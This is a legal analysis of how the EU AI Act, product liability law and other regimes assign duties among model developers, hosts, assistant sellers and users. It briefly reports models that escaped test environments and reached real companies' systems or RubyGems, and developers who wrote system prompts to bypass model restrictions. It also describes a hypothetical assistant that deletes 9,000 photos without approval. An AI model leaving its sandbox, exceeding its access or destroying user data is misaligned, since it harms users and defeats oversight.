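The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition, which largely follows the OECD's wording, into seven elements. Most exclude very little. For instance, all software runs on a machine, and a system "may" adapt after release but does not have to. The main test is whether the system infers how to generate its outputs, either through machine learning or by reasoning from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

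The Commission excludes four groups of software:

- programs that improve or speed up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as filtering a list of customers
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions by hand-written rules
- simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

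The traditional chess opponent that complicated Fedora's rule is therefore not an AI system, but a chess program with trained weights, like those Debian distributes, probably is.

These boundaries are hard to apply, partly because the guidelines are inconsistent. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. They include search among the techniques of AI, yet exclude the chess program, which works by searching.

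The treatment of regression is more likely to cause trouble. Linear and logistic regression are common statistical methods that fit a formula to past data. The guidelines mention them as traditional methods outside the definition, but the sentence could refer to regression itself or only to software that speeds it up. Banks have long used logistic regression to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. A bank could argue that its scoring software is exempt because the method is old, although being refused a loan affects the applicant in the same way whichever method is used.

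The exclusion for simple predictions covers software whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, so a developer might have to build the simpler version to find out whether the law applies.

Language models still clearly fall within the definition. However, the European Commission leaves the distinction between systems and models out of these guidelines, and that distinction matters more for a coding assistant. The Commission also points out that the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems. The duties depend on separate lists of prohibited practices, high-risk uses and situations that require transparency. Schuett made much the same point about the 2021 proposal when he called its definition an "empty shell".

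### When a model is general-purpose, and when it becomes someone else's

The Commission classifies models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations with decimal numbers. It will usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large collection of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk.

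The lower threshold is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The European Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

The Commission deliberately uses "model" in a broad sense. It treats everything a developer does to a model after starting the main training run, including compressing it, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A 4-bit version from the original developer therefore needs no new set of documents. A different rule applies if another company makes the compressed copy.

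Under that rule, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again computation, and the modification must use more than a third of the amount used for the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original amount, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. In this example, that would lower the threshold about thirtyfold, to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

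Compressing a model or training a small adapter normally takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to exceed that threshold. Eight months later, Anysphere released Composer 2, which is built on a Moonshot model. If a quarter of the total computation went into Moonshot's base model and the rest into Anysphere's training, Anysphere used three times as much as the original training, or nine times the threshold. If it supplies Composer 2 in the EU, Anysphere is probably the provider of a new general-purpose model, assuming that a model specialised in code is still general enough. Its duties would cover only the modification, so it would have to summarise the training data it had added, and Moonshot would remain responsible for the rest.

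The rule works well here because it makes each company responsible for the part of the training it knows about. It works less well for small changes with large effects. Sun and colleagues noted that fine-tuning that takes little computation can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission could still treat whoever made the change as a provider, because the legal test is how significant the change is, but someone who had checked only the compute threshold would not expect that.

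### How article 25 moves duties along the chain

Roles under the Act can change after a product is on sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces the current text of the main rule. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system in three situations:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- it makes a "substantial modification" to such a system
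- it changes the purpose of some other system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk

The company that first supplied the system then stops being its provider, but it has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific, and it now includes supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying in its terms that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

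Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Free and open-source tools are exempt from article 25(4), but general-purpose models are not, even under an open licence. Read literally, the article would require Mistral to have a written agreement with every company that downloaded its weights for a hiring tool, including companies it did not know about. A developer could probably do this only through standard terms that come with the download.

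### One coding assistant from three companies

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights. A second company hosts them unchanged and sells access through an API. A third sells a coding assistant under its own name, and the assistant's agent program sends requests to that API. An employer buys the assistant for its programmers.

| Company | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
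| Trains the weights | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Hosts them | No clear role |
| Sells the assistant | Provider of an AI system, and a downstream provider |
| Employs the programmers | Deployer |

The seller is the provider of the system even though it owns neither the weights nor the servers. That is reasonable, because it chose both suppliers, wrote the program that carries out actions and put its name on the result. A programmer who uses the same assistant for a hobby is not a deployer.

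The inference provider does not clearly fit any role. It isn't the model's provider, because it neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it. It isn't a distributor, because distributors supply AI systems, not bare models. Nor is it obviously a deployer, since it runs a bare model for other people's use. The European Commission gives four examples of who counts as a model's provider. In the closest one, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the provider. But a repository only stores the files, whereas an inference provider also runs the model and receives the prompts.

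A host can acquire a role under the Act by doing more than hosting. If it offers the model through a chat page under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI system. If it trains the model further, using more than a third of the original training computation, it probably becomes a model provider. The Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines also deal with intermediaries, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), but they concern only notices and labels.

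A company can also become a model's provider without intending to. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where its model may be used, and the assistant's seller offers its product there anyway, the European Commission would treat the seller as the provider of both the model and the system. The seller would then have to summarise training data it had never seen, which it may be unable to do. This probably keeps such models out of European products, which may be the intention.

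The distinction between model and system also affects who supervises the assistant. The Commission's AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. Under the amended Act, it also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company, or another company in the same group, developed both. With some exceptions, national authorities supervise the other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise Claude Code. If an assistant used another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant. If Mistral sold one assistant based on Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and another based on its own model, the two assistants could have different supervisors.

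### What the assistant's makers and users have to do now

Writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the seller's duties are fairly light. It has to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and that any content the system generates is marked in a way machines can detect. The employer has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, which used to require efforts to ensure a "sufficient level" of understanding.

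The Act mostly exempts an assistant that is free software, like Vibe, from its rules on AI systems. The exemption does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or the transparency rules.

The notice rule protects people, and according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, it does not cover an agent that communicates only with another machine. On that reading, a shopping assistant such as Comet would have to be recognisable as AI to the customer but not to Amazon's website, so the rule would not have required the label Amazon wanted.

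Some of the Act's duties have applied since 2025. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (European Commission press release, 2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
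| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency, and the Commission's enforcement powers |
| December 2026 | Marking for generative systems already on the market in August, and a ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems with a high-risk use, such as hiring or credit scoring |
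| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The ninth prohibition covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It bans supplying a system that is made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system to make the material.

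The Official Journal of the European Union lists cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse among the possible safeguards. Only whoever trains the model can do the first two. An inference provider can filter outputs, and the company that runs the service is best placed to detect abuse. The prohibition applies to whoever supplies the "AI system", so the seller of an app built on another company's model may have to rely on filters or choose a different model. The broad term is useful here because the app's seller cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the model's weights, as the developers of AlienChat tried to do in Shanghai. The amendment requires only safeguards that are reasonable for the specific system and the way it is released.

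### The same assistant reads job applications

Now suppose the employer's personnel department copies 400 CVs into a folder and gives the coding assistant a standing instruction to rank the candidates for each vacancy. The model, the host and the agent program have not changed.

The Act lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank, Schnurr (2026) discusses a company that builds such a tool on a general-purpose system through an API. Under article 25(1)(c), that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has not changed the technology. By the same reasoning, the employer with the folder of CVs would go from deployer to provider and take on a provider's duties, including assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

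This is a sensible result. The developer of the weights could not have known that anyone would use them to rank these 400 people, and the employer could have chosen not to. The separate rules for models also help the employer, because the model's developer may still owe information to companies that build systems on the model, even if the assistant's seller has avoided its duty to help. If the developer has used the exemption for open-source models, the employer may have to rely on public information.

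The employer does not have these duties yet, because article 25 applies to hiring systems only from 2 December 2027. Products of a type already on the market before then do not have to meet the rules until somebody significantly changes their design.

The change of purpose is not always so clear. Schnurr also describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare the candidates' skills. If that is enough to create a high-risk system, many employers could become providers through ordinary office use. If it isn't, an employer could have the assistant produce the comparison that effectively decides the ranking and still claim that a person ranked the candidates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. These companies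 have an interest in a narrow reading, but the rule is still ambiguous.

Changes earlier in the chain can also affect a hiring tool. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the tool's underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor planned for such updates in its original assessment.

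The same question arises if an inference provider starts running the model at lower precision without telling anyone, and the tool then no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirements. Article 25 covers a substantial modification by any third party, so read literally, it could make the host the provider of a hiring tool it did not know about. An authority would probably look to the vendor first, but the vendor may not have noticed the change. A written agreement under article 25(4) could prevent this by requiring the host to announce changes to the model or its precision. According to the European Commission page, the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, which would be a good place for that requirement.

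### The dispute over agents

The Act does not define "agent". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in April 2026 that it nevertheless covers agents, mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The law firm ECIJA described the Commission's updated guidance in May, in a note titled *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), where "brokers" means agents.

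According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent is usually an AI system because it typically contains a general-purpose model and has some kind of interface. The rules for models and systems both apply, and the Act needs no separate category for agents. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is preliminary.

It is convincing to classify an agent program joined to a model as an AI system, because the combination receives input, infers what to do and affects its surroundings, as article 3(1) describes. The critics' better arguments concern what happens after the classification.

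One of them is about purpose. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the use its provider intends. Schnurr argues that article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose comes from their own behaviour. Suppose a manager tells an agent with access to email and personnel files to arrange interviews for a sales job by Friday. The agent reads 60 applications and invites eight people, so it has selected candidates even though nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system.

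According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That could make the interview agent high-risk, but someone still has to be its provider. The manager only typed a sentence, and the vendor may never have intended the product for recruitment. The employer seems the best candidate, because it gave the program access to the applications. It would help to have an explicit rule that whoever grants an agent its permissions is responsible for the purposes they make possible, although this would be demanding for a small firm that accepts the default settings.

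Assessing autonomy in the model creates a related difficulty. According to the European Commission, a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as having systemic risk. But those properties depend heavily on the agent program. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code than with another program. A developer that tests its model with a weak program could, in good faith, underestimate what customers will be able to do with a better one.

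The sharpest disagreement in 2026 was about models that cause harm before release. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission argued that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Since August, the AI Office has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

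Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, which depends on someone placing a product on the market or putting it into service.

The Act's text supports his doubts. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for those activities before they are placed on the market. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that got out of a simulation it was supposed to stay in does not fit that definition very well.

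The Commission, however, counts a model as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes much of a company's commercial software might qualify. Tests of a model already on sale also fall within the period the Commission describes. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. This suggests the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some testing incidents.

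On balance, the Commission's position is strong for models already available but much weaker for others. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

Even a clear power to withdraw a model might not address the cause of such an incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can shut one model down and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators could restrict internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. This restriction would apply to the program and test environment around the model, so it would still work if the company changed the weights. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

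### Should the host have a role of its own?

Regulating models separately from systems fixed a serious weakness of the 2021 proposal. It put the duties about training data on the company that chose the data, regardless of who later runs the model. Similarly, the rules for systems make whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for the change, such as an employer that uses a coding assistant for recruitment. Both rules work better than they would if they applied simply to "AI".

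The inference provider was easier to overlook in a law about products because it supplies a continuing service. The case for giving it a role is that only it can delete prompts, tell customers that it has changed the model, and notice when one account sends thousands of requests for help with fraud. When a third party hosts an unmodified open-weight model, the Act may give no one a direct duty to do any of these things.

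However, the GDPR already covers part of this. The Act leaves it in force, so a host that receives personal data has duties about keeping and deleting it. A law firm would still need a contract to cover a merger agreement that contains no personal data. A full set of provider duties would also be excessive for a small company that only rents servers, installs vLLM and runs a model somebody else trained. It could not write the training summary, which the developer has already had to publish.

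A narrower duty would be easier to justify. It could require anyone who runs a general-purpose model for paying customers to state the model's exact version and numerical precision, announce changes, and disclose how long they keep prompts. Article 25(4) can already lead to such commitments in contracts when the customer provides a high-risk system, but it doesn't help the buyer of an ordinary coding assistant.

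The Commission can resolve some of the uncertainty without new legislation. It has promised to review its model guidelines as the technology and the market change. It could add a fifth example to its list of who counts as a provider, covering a company that runs another developer's published weights without changing them.

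## Product safety and liability: finding the product and its maker

A company that only hosts another developer's model may have no clear role under the EU AI Act. Someone who suffers a loss because of that model still has to decide whom to sue, and may know only the name shown on the screen.

A person seeking compensation usually has to show that somebody was careless. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was, but the claimant still has to identify the product and its maker. That is easy for a toaster, which leaves the factory as one object, but harder for an assistant, which may be partly a program on a laptop and partly a service in a data centre, and which several companies can change after the sale.

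Whether something counts as a product or a service can decide a liability case. In June 2025 a Chinese user, Mr Liang, asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot made up a campus, repeated that it existed and promised compensation. Liang sued and lost. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court classed AI-generated content as a service, so the stricter rules for products did not apply.

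### What the EU counts as a product

The EU's previous rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud.

| Term | Meaning, slightly shortened | In an assistant |
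|---|---|---|
| Product | Any movable thing, including electricity and software | The agent program |
| Component | Any item, tangible or not, that is built into a product or connected to it | The trained model |
| Related service | A digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions; it counts as a component | The inference provider's service |
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops a product, has one developed, or puts its own name on it | The program's author and the company whose brand it carries |
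| Manufacturer's control | The manufacturer supplies a component or consents to it, or can still update the product | Depends on who chose the model |

The directive does not apply to services as such, but a related service becomes part of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. One of the directive's examples is the live traffic data supplied to a navigation system. Internet access does not count, because the manufacturer cannot control it. A model on a remote server fits the same description as the traffic data, since most assistants cannot work without one.

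The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, including the content of media files and e-books and even "the mere source code of software". It lists AI systems as software but does not mention trained models. A model running on a host's servers appears to be software, but a downloaded file of weights is harder to classify because it does nothing until another program loads it. The classification rarely matters if the assistant's maker chose the model, since a component can be "any item". It matters more when the user connects a model that the maker never approved, because the model's developer is then liable only if the model is itself a product.

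Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, a date the EU has since corrected by one day, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

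Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. An assistant first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update.

### A photo assistant deletes the wrong files

Suppose a camera shop in Germany sells a photo assistant under its own brand. A software firm wrote the agent program for the shop. A third company trained the model, and a fourth runs the model and answers the program's requests. All four companies are in the EU. A customer asks the assistant to remove duplicates from her family album, and it permanently deletes 9,000 pictures that were not duplicates. She has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €1,400.

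The directive covers this loss because it covers the destruction of data not used professionally. If she could have downloaded the pictures again for free, she would probably have had no material loss to claim. If she sometimes sold her photographs, the directive would not cover the data, even though most of the album was private. Its rule for physical property is more generous and would still cover a laptop used for both work and family.

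| Company | Why the customer may be able to sue it | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shop | Its name is on the product, which makes it a manufacturer | The product was not defective |
| Software firm | It developed the program | The product was not defective |
| Model developer | Its model is a component | The model was sound, or the program's design caused the defect |
| Inference provider | Its service is a component | It ran the model properly, or the program's design caused the defect |

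The inference provider's position is the least certain. The directive lists "a provider of a related service" among the businesses it covers, whereas the AI Act does not list inference providers. But the directive's article on liability refers to the "manufacturer" of a defective component, and that word does not fit a company running somebody else's model well. A court would probably still apply the article to the inference provider, because the directive defines a component to include a related service.

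The shop's liability depends heavily on the brand. If the shop had sold the assistant under the software firm's name, it would have been a distributor, liable only if it failed to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the customer's request.

The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In a claim against the shop, she does not have to show which part failed.

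The companies hold most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the shop to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as a log of the model's requests and the commands that the program ran. If the shop refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which might include deleting originals when someone asked for duplicates.

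If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The directive says she does not have to explain the characteristics of an AI system to benefit from this rule. The shop can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A claim against the model's developer is harder, because she would have to show that the model itself was defective and made the product defective. Suppose the log shows that the model wrongly marked the pictures as duplicates and the program deleted them without asking. Models make such mistakes, so the more convincing defect is the program's design, which let one mistake cause a permanent deletion. The developer could escape liability by proving that the defect came from that design, but the shop and the software firm would remain liable.

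A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It cannot use that defence when the defect comes from a related service or an update within its control. If the host switches to less precise weights in March and the assistant starts confusing similar faces, the shop cannot avoid liability by showing that the assistant worked in January. The shop therefore has a strong reason to require in its contract that the host give notice of such changes.

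The result may differ if the customer entered the address of a model she had found herself. A manufacturer does not consent to a component just by making the connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The shop would still be liable for a defect in the program, such as deleting without approval, but probably not for the model.

Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. If volunteers had trained the model and the shop had built it into a paid assistant, the customer could sue the shop but not the volunteers. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers would find it harder to claim this exemption.

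### Does the victim need to know about the parts?

These distinctions can seem unhelpful to someone who has just lost an album. She bought one thing from one shop, and a law that made her sue four companies in turn would mainly help those companies blame one another. This is a good argument for a broad word such as "product", and against any liability rule that makes victims identify the faulty part before they can receive any compensation.

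Joint and several liability answers much of this objection. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The customer can collect €1,400 from the camera shop without pursuing the other companies. The shop can then seek repayment from the other liable companies under national law. If the software firm's program had no approval step and the model worked as promised, the shop would pursue the software firm.

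The parts still matter in that second dispute, but now businesses with contracts and technical records are arguing about them. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the customer can sue the software firm instead. Suing the model's developer or the host helps her only if she can prove a defect in what they supplied.

The European Parliament and Council also barred companies from using their terms of service to exclude liability to the victim. A company's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by planting malicious instructions in a file that the assistant read. But a court can reduce the customer's compensation if she was careless herself.

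The arrangement is tougher on the shop. The ban on excluding liability protects the injured person, so a large model supplier may still use its contract to limit what the shop can recover from it. A small software company can also get the shop to agree to waive any claim for repayment. The shop could then have to pay for a fault it had no practical way to detect. This is defensible because the shop chose its suppliers, put its name on the product and can buy insurance, while the customer could do none of these things. It will probably make small retailers more cautious about selling assistants under their own brands.

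Having one defendant to sue does not help a customer whose loss the directive does not cover. The directive excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they accompany damage that it does cover. If the assistant had spent €1,400 on unwanted lenses instead of deleting pictures, the customer would have to claim under contract or another law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning that the bank JPMorgan Chase gave on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an agent would bear any resulting losses.

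A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the MEP Brando Benifei discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament was split in October over reviving such rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for the deleted album, which the new directive already covers. It is weaker for a bad purchase or a discriminatory decision, because there is no broken product to examine.

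### Remote services in security and medical-device law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also covers products that combine a program with a remote service, but it defines the product more narrowly. It requires manufacturers to make connected products secure and to fix vulnerabilities. A "product with digital elements" includes its "remote data processing" only if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing and the manufacturer designed and developed the software for it, or had this done under its own responsibility.

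If the photo assistant sends pictures to software that its manufacturer built for this purpose, that software is part of the product even though it runs in a data centre. If the assistant instead calls another company's general-purpose model through a standard API, the model probably fails the second condition and so is not part of the product. The assistant's maker still has to assess the security risks of the whole assistant, including dangerous commands in answers from outside, but it is not responsible for patching the other company's servers.

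The two boundaries suit different remedies. A shop can pay for damage caused by a service it chose but did not build, but it cannot repair that service's code. Extending the Cyber Resilience Act to everything the Product Liability Directive counts as a component would therefore give many manufacturers duties they could not carry out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a use such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software distinguishes the device from the model inside it. The model is a mathematical construct that produces an inference from new data, and the device is the product that uses one or more models for a medical purpose.

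The maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans would describe the data behind the model and how often the model misses a stroke. The maker would also have to deal with matters outside the model, such as whether a tired doctor could misread the warning on the screen, or whether doctors see the alerts at all, since even a model that finds 95% of strokes is of little use if they don't.

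The distinction also helps with updates. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes to the model and the tests each changed version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can retrain the model within those limits without a new application each time. A host that replaced the model without telling the maker would break this arrangement, so the maker needs control over the version it uses. The FDA can examine the model closely while holding one company, the device maker, responsible for the result.

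### Where courts have located the fault

In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an app that ran on a foreign company's model. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan. Examiners sampled 12,495 conversations from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one such conversation.

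The appeal depended partly on how the technology works. The court adjourned in January 2026 to await expert opinions, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. It gave its final ruling on 3 December. The ruling left the sentences at four years and 18 months but changed the offence from "making" obscene materials for profit to "making and disseminating" them, according to Liu (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

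Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about that label throughout the case. The trial prosecutors charged the two men only with disseminating the material. The trial court convicted them of making it, largely because they had written system prompts to get around the model's restrictions. Both labels describe what the developers did with the app, so the court did not have to decide under either one whether the foreign company that trained the model had done anything wrong.

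A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, explained the reasoning more fully in the case of six people who had bypassed a base model's restrictions and sold a service that produced more than 370,000 images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. According to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court replied that users acted only within a framework that the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

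The judge in Yuyao said that a generative model is not in itself a criminal tool, because it usually comes with filters that block illegal material. That is a sensible reason to look at the people who defeated the filters. It would offer less protection to a developer who released a model without filters or trained one specifically to produce illegal images.

In a copyright case from November 2025, a Shanghai court found the user at fault instead. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that it cleared the AI platform, which had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement. The platform had tried to prevent infringement, whereas AlienChat's developers had worked to enable the forbidden output. In each case the court examined what a particular person had done, and a finding that "the AI" produced the material would not have settled that question.

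American product liability law can also be hard to apply to a chatbot's words, because it generally does not extend to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, brought by two readers who had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court treated the book as a product but not the mistaken information in it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the distinction. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way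 to exclude indecent content. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

An age check is separate from the conversation, and the company that runs the app can add one without changing the model. A complaint that a character was manipulative or encouraged dependence is harder to separate from the conversation. That behaviour reaches the user only as words, but it can come from training and system prompts, which are design choices. A court that excluded every claim about words would exempt the features that most distinguish a chatbot from other apps. If it allowed all such claims, it might make companies liable for ideas that a novelist could publish freely.

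Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had helped build its models into the app. Conway let that claim continue too, on the theory that a component's maker can be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into a defective product. The families and companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app or Google's contribution was defective. The ruling is useful mainly for showing how such a claim can be made. Garcia could sue both companies, but she needed different facts against each.

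### Colorado stops saying "artificial intelligence"

Colorado instead dropped the term "artificial intelligence" from its law, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act from 1 January 2027. The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than "high-risk artificial intelligence systems", the term used in the 2024 act. It covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or classifications.

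The duties apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision about someone, such as one about a job, a lease, a loan, insurance or health care. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the new term covers more software than the old one, because the technology no longer has to "infer" anything. A short script that compares an applicant's income with the rent could therefore count, unless an exception applies.

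Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law more because of the burdens it imposed than because of its vocabulary. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes growing concern about overregulation and a bipartisan committee that recommended the changes. The new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new bill, calling the 2024 law "pretty aggressive". A large AI developer had also challenged the 2024 law in federal court in April, with support from the US Department of Justice.

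Those pressures explain the lighter duties but not the use of a term that covers more software. The broader term does have an advantage, though. A bank that hoped to escape the EU's definition by using an old statistical method would gain little from that argument in Colorado, where the applicant's rights depend on the decision, whether or not the calculation is advanced enough to count as AI.

Holland & Knight describes the change as a broadening because the law now covers a wider range of technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) calls the new statute narrower and emphasises its framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. A landlord who screens tenants with a simple formula may be regulated for the first time, while one who uses a language model may have to prepare fewer documents than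 under the old law.

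## Technical standards: how vague definitions are passed on

Colorado defined its own term for the technology it regulates. Legislators more often borrow a definition from a standards body, which may itself have borrowed it. To trace these borrowings, Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, counting some sources twice. Most definitions that major organisations use go back to one textbook and a few OECD papers.

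The shortage of definitions of "AI model" is awkward for any law that gives duties to model developers. The EU AI Act, for example, defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model".

### From a textbook to a statute

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents contain a model, meaning knowledge about "how the world works". A kitchen robot that cannot see into a closed fridge might use its model to predict that the milk has gone sour. Another part of the robot's program decides whether to throw the milk away.

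| Text | What "model" means |
|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 2009 edition | Knowledge of how the world works, which only some agents have |
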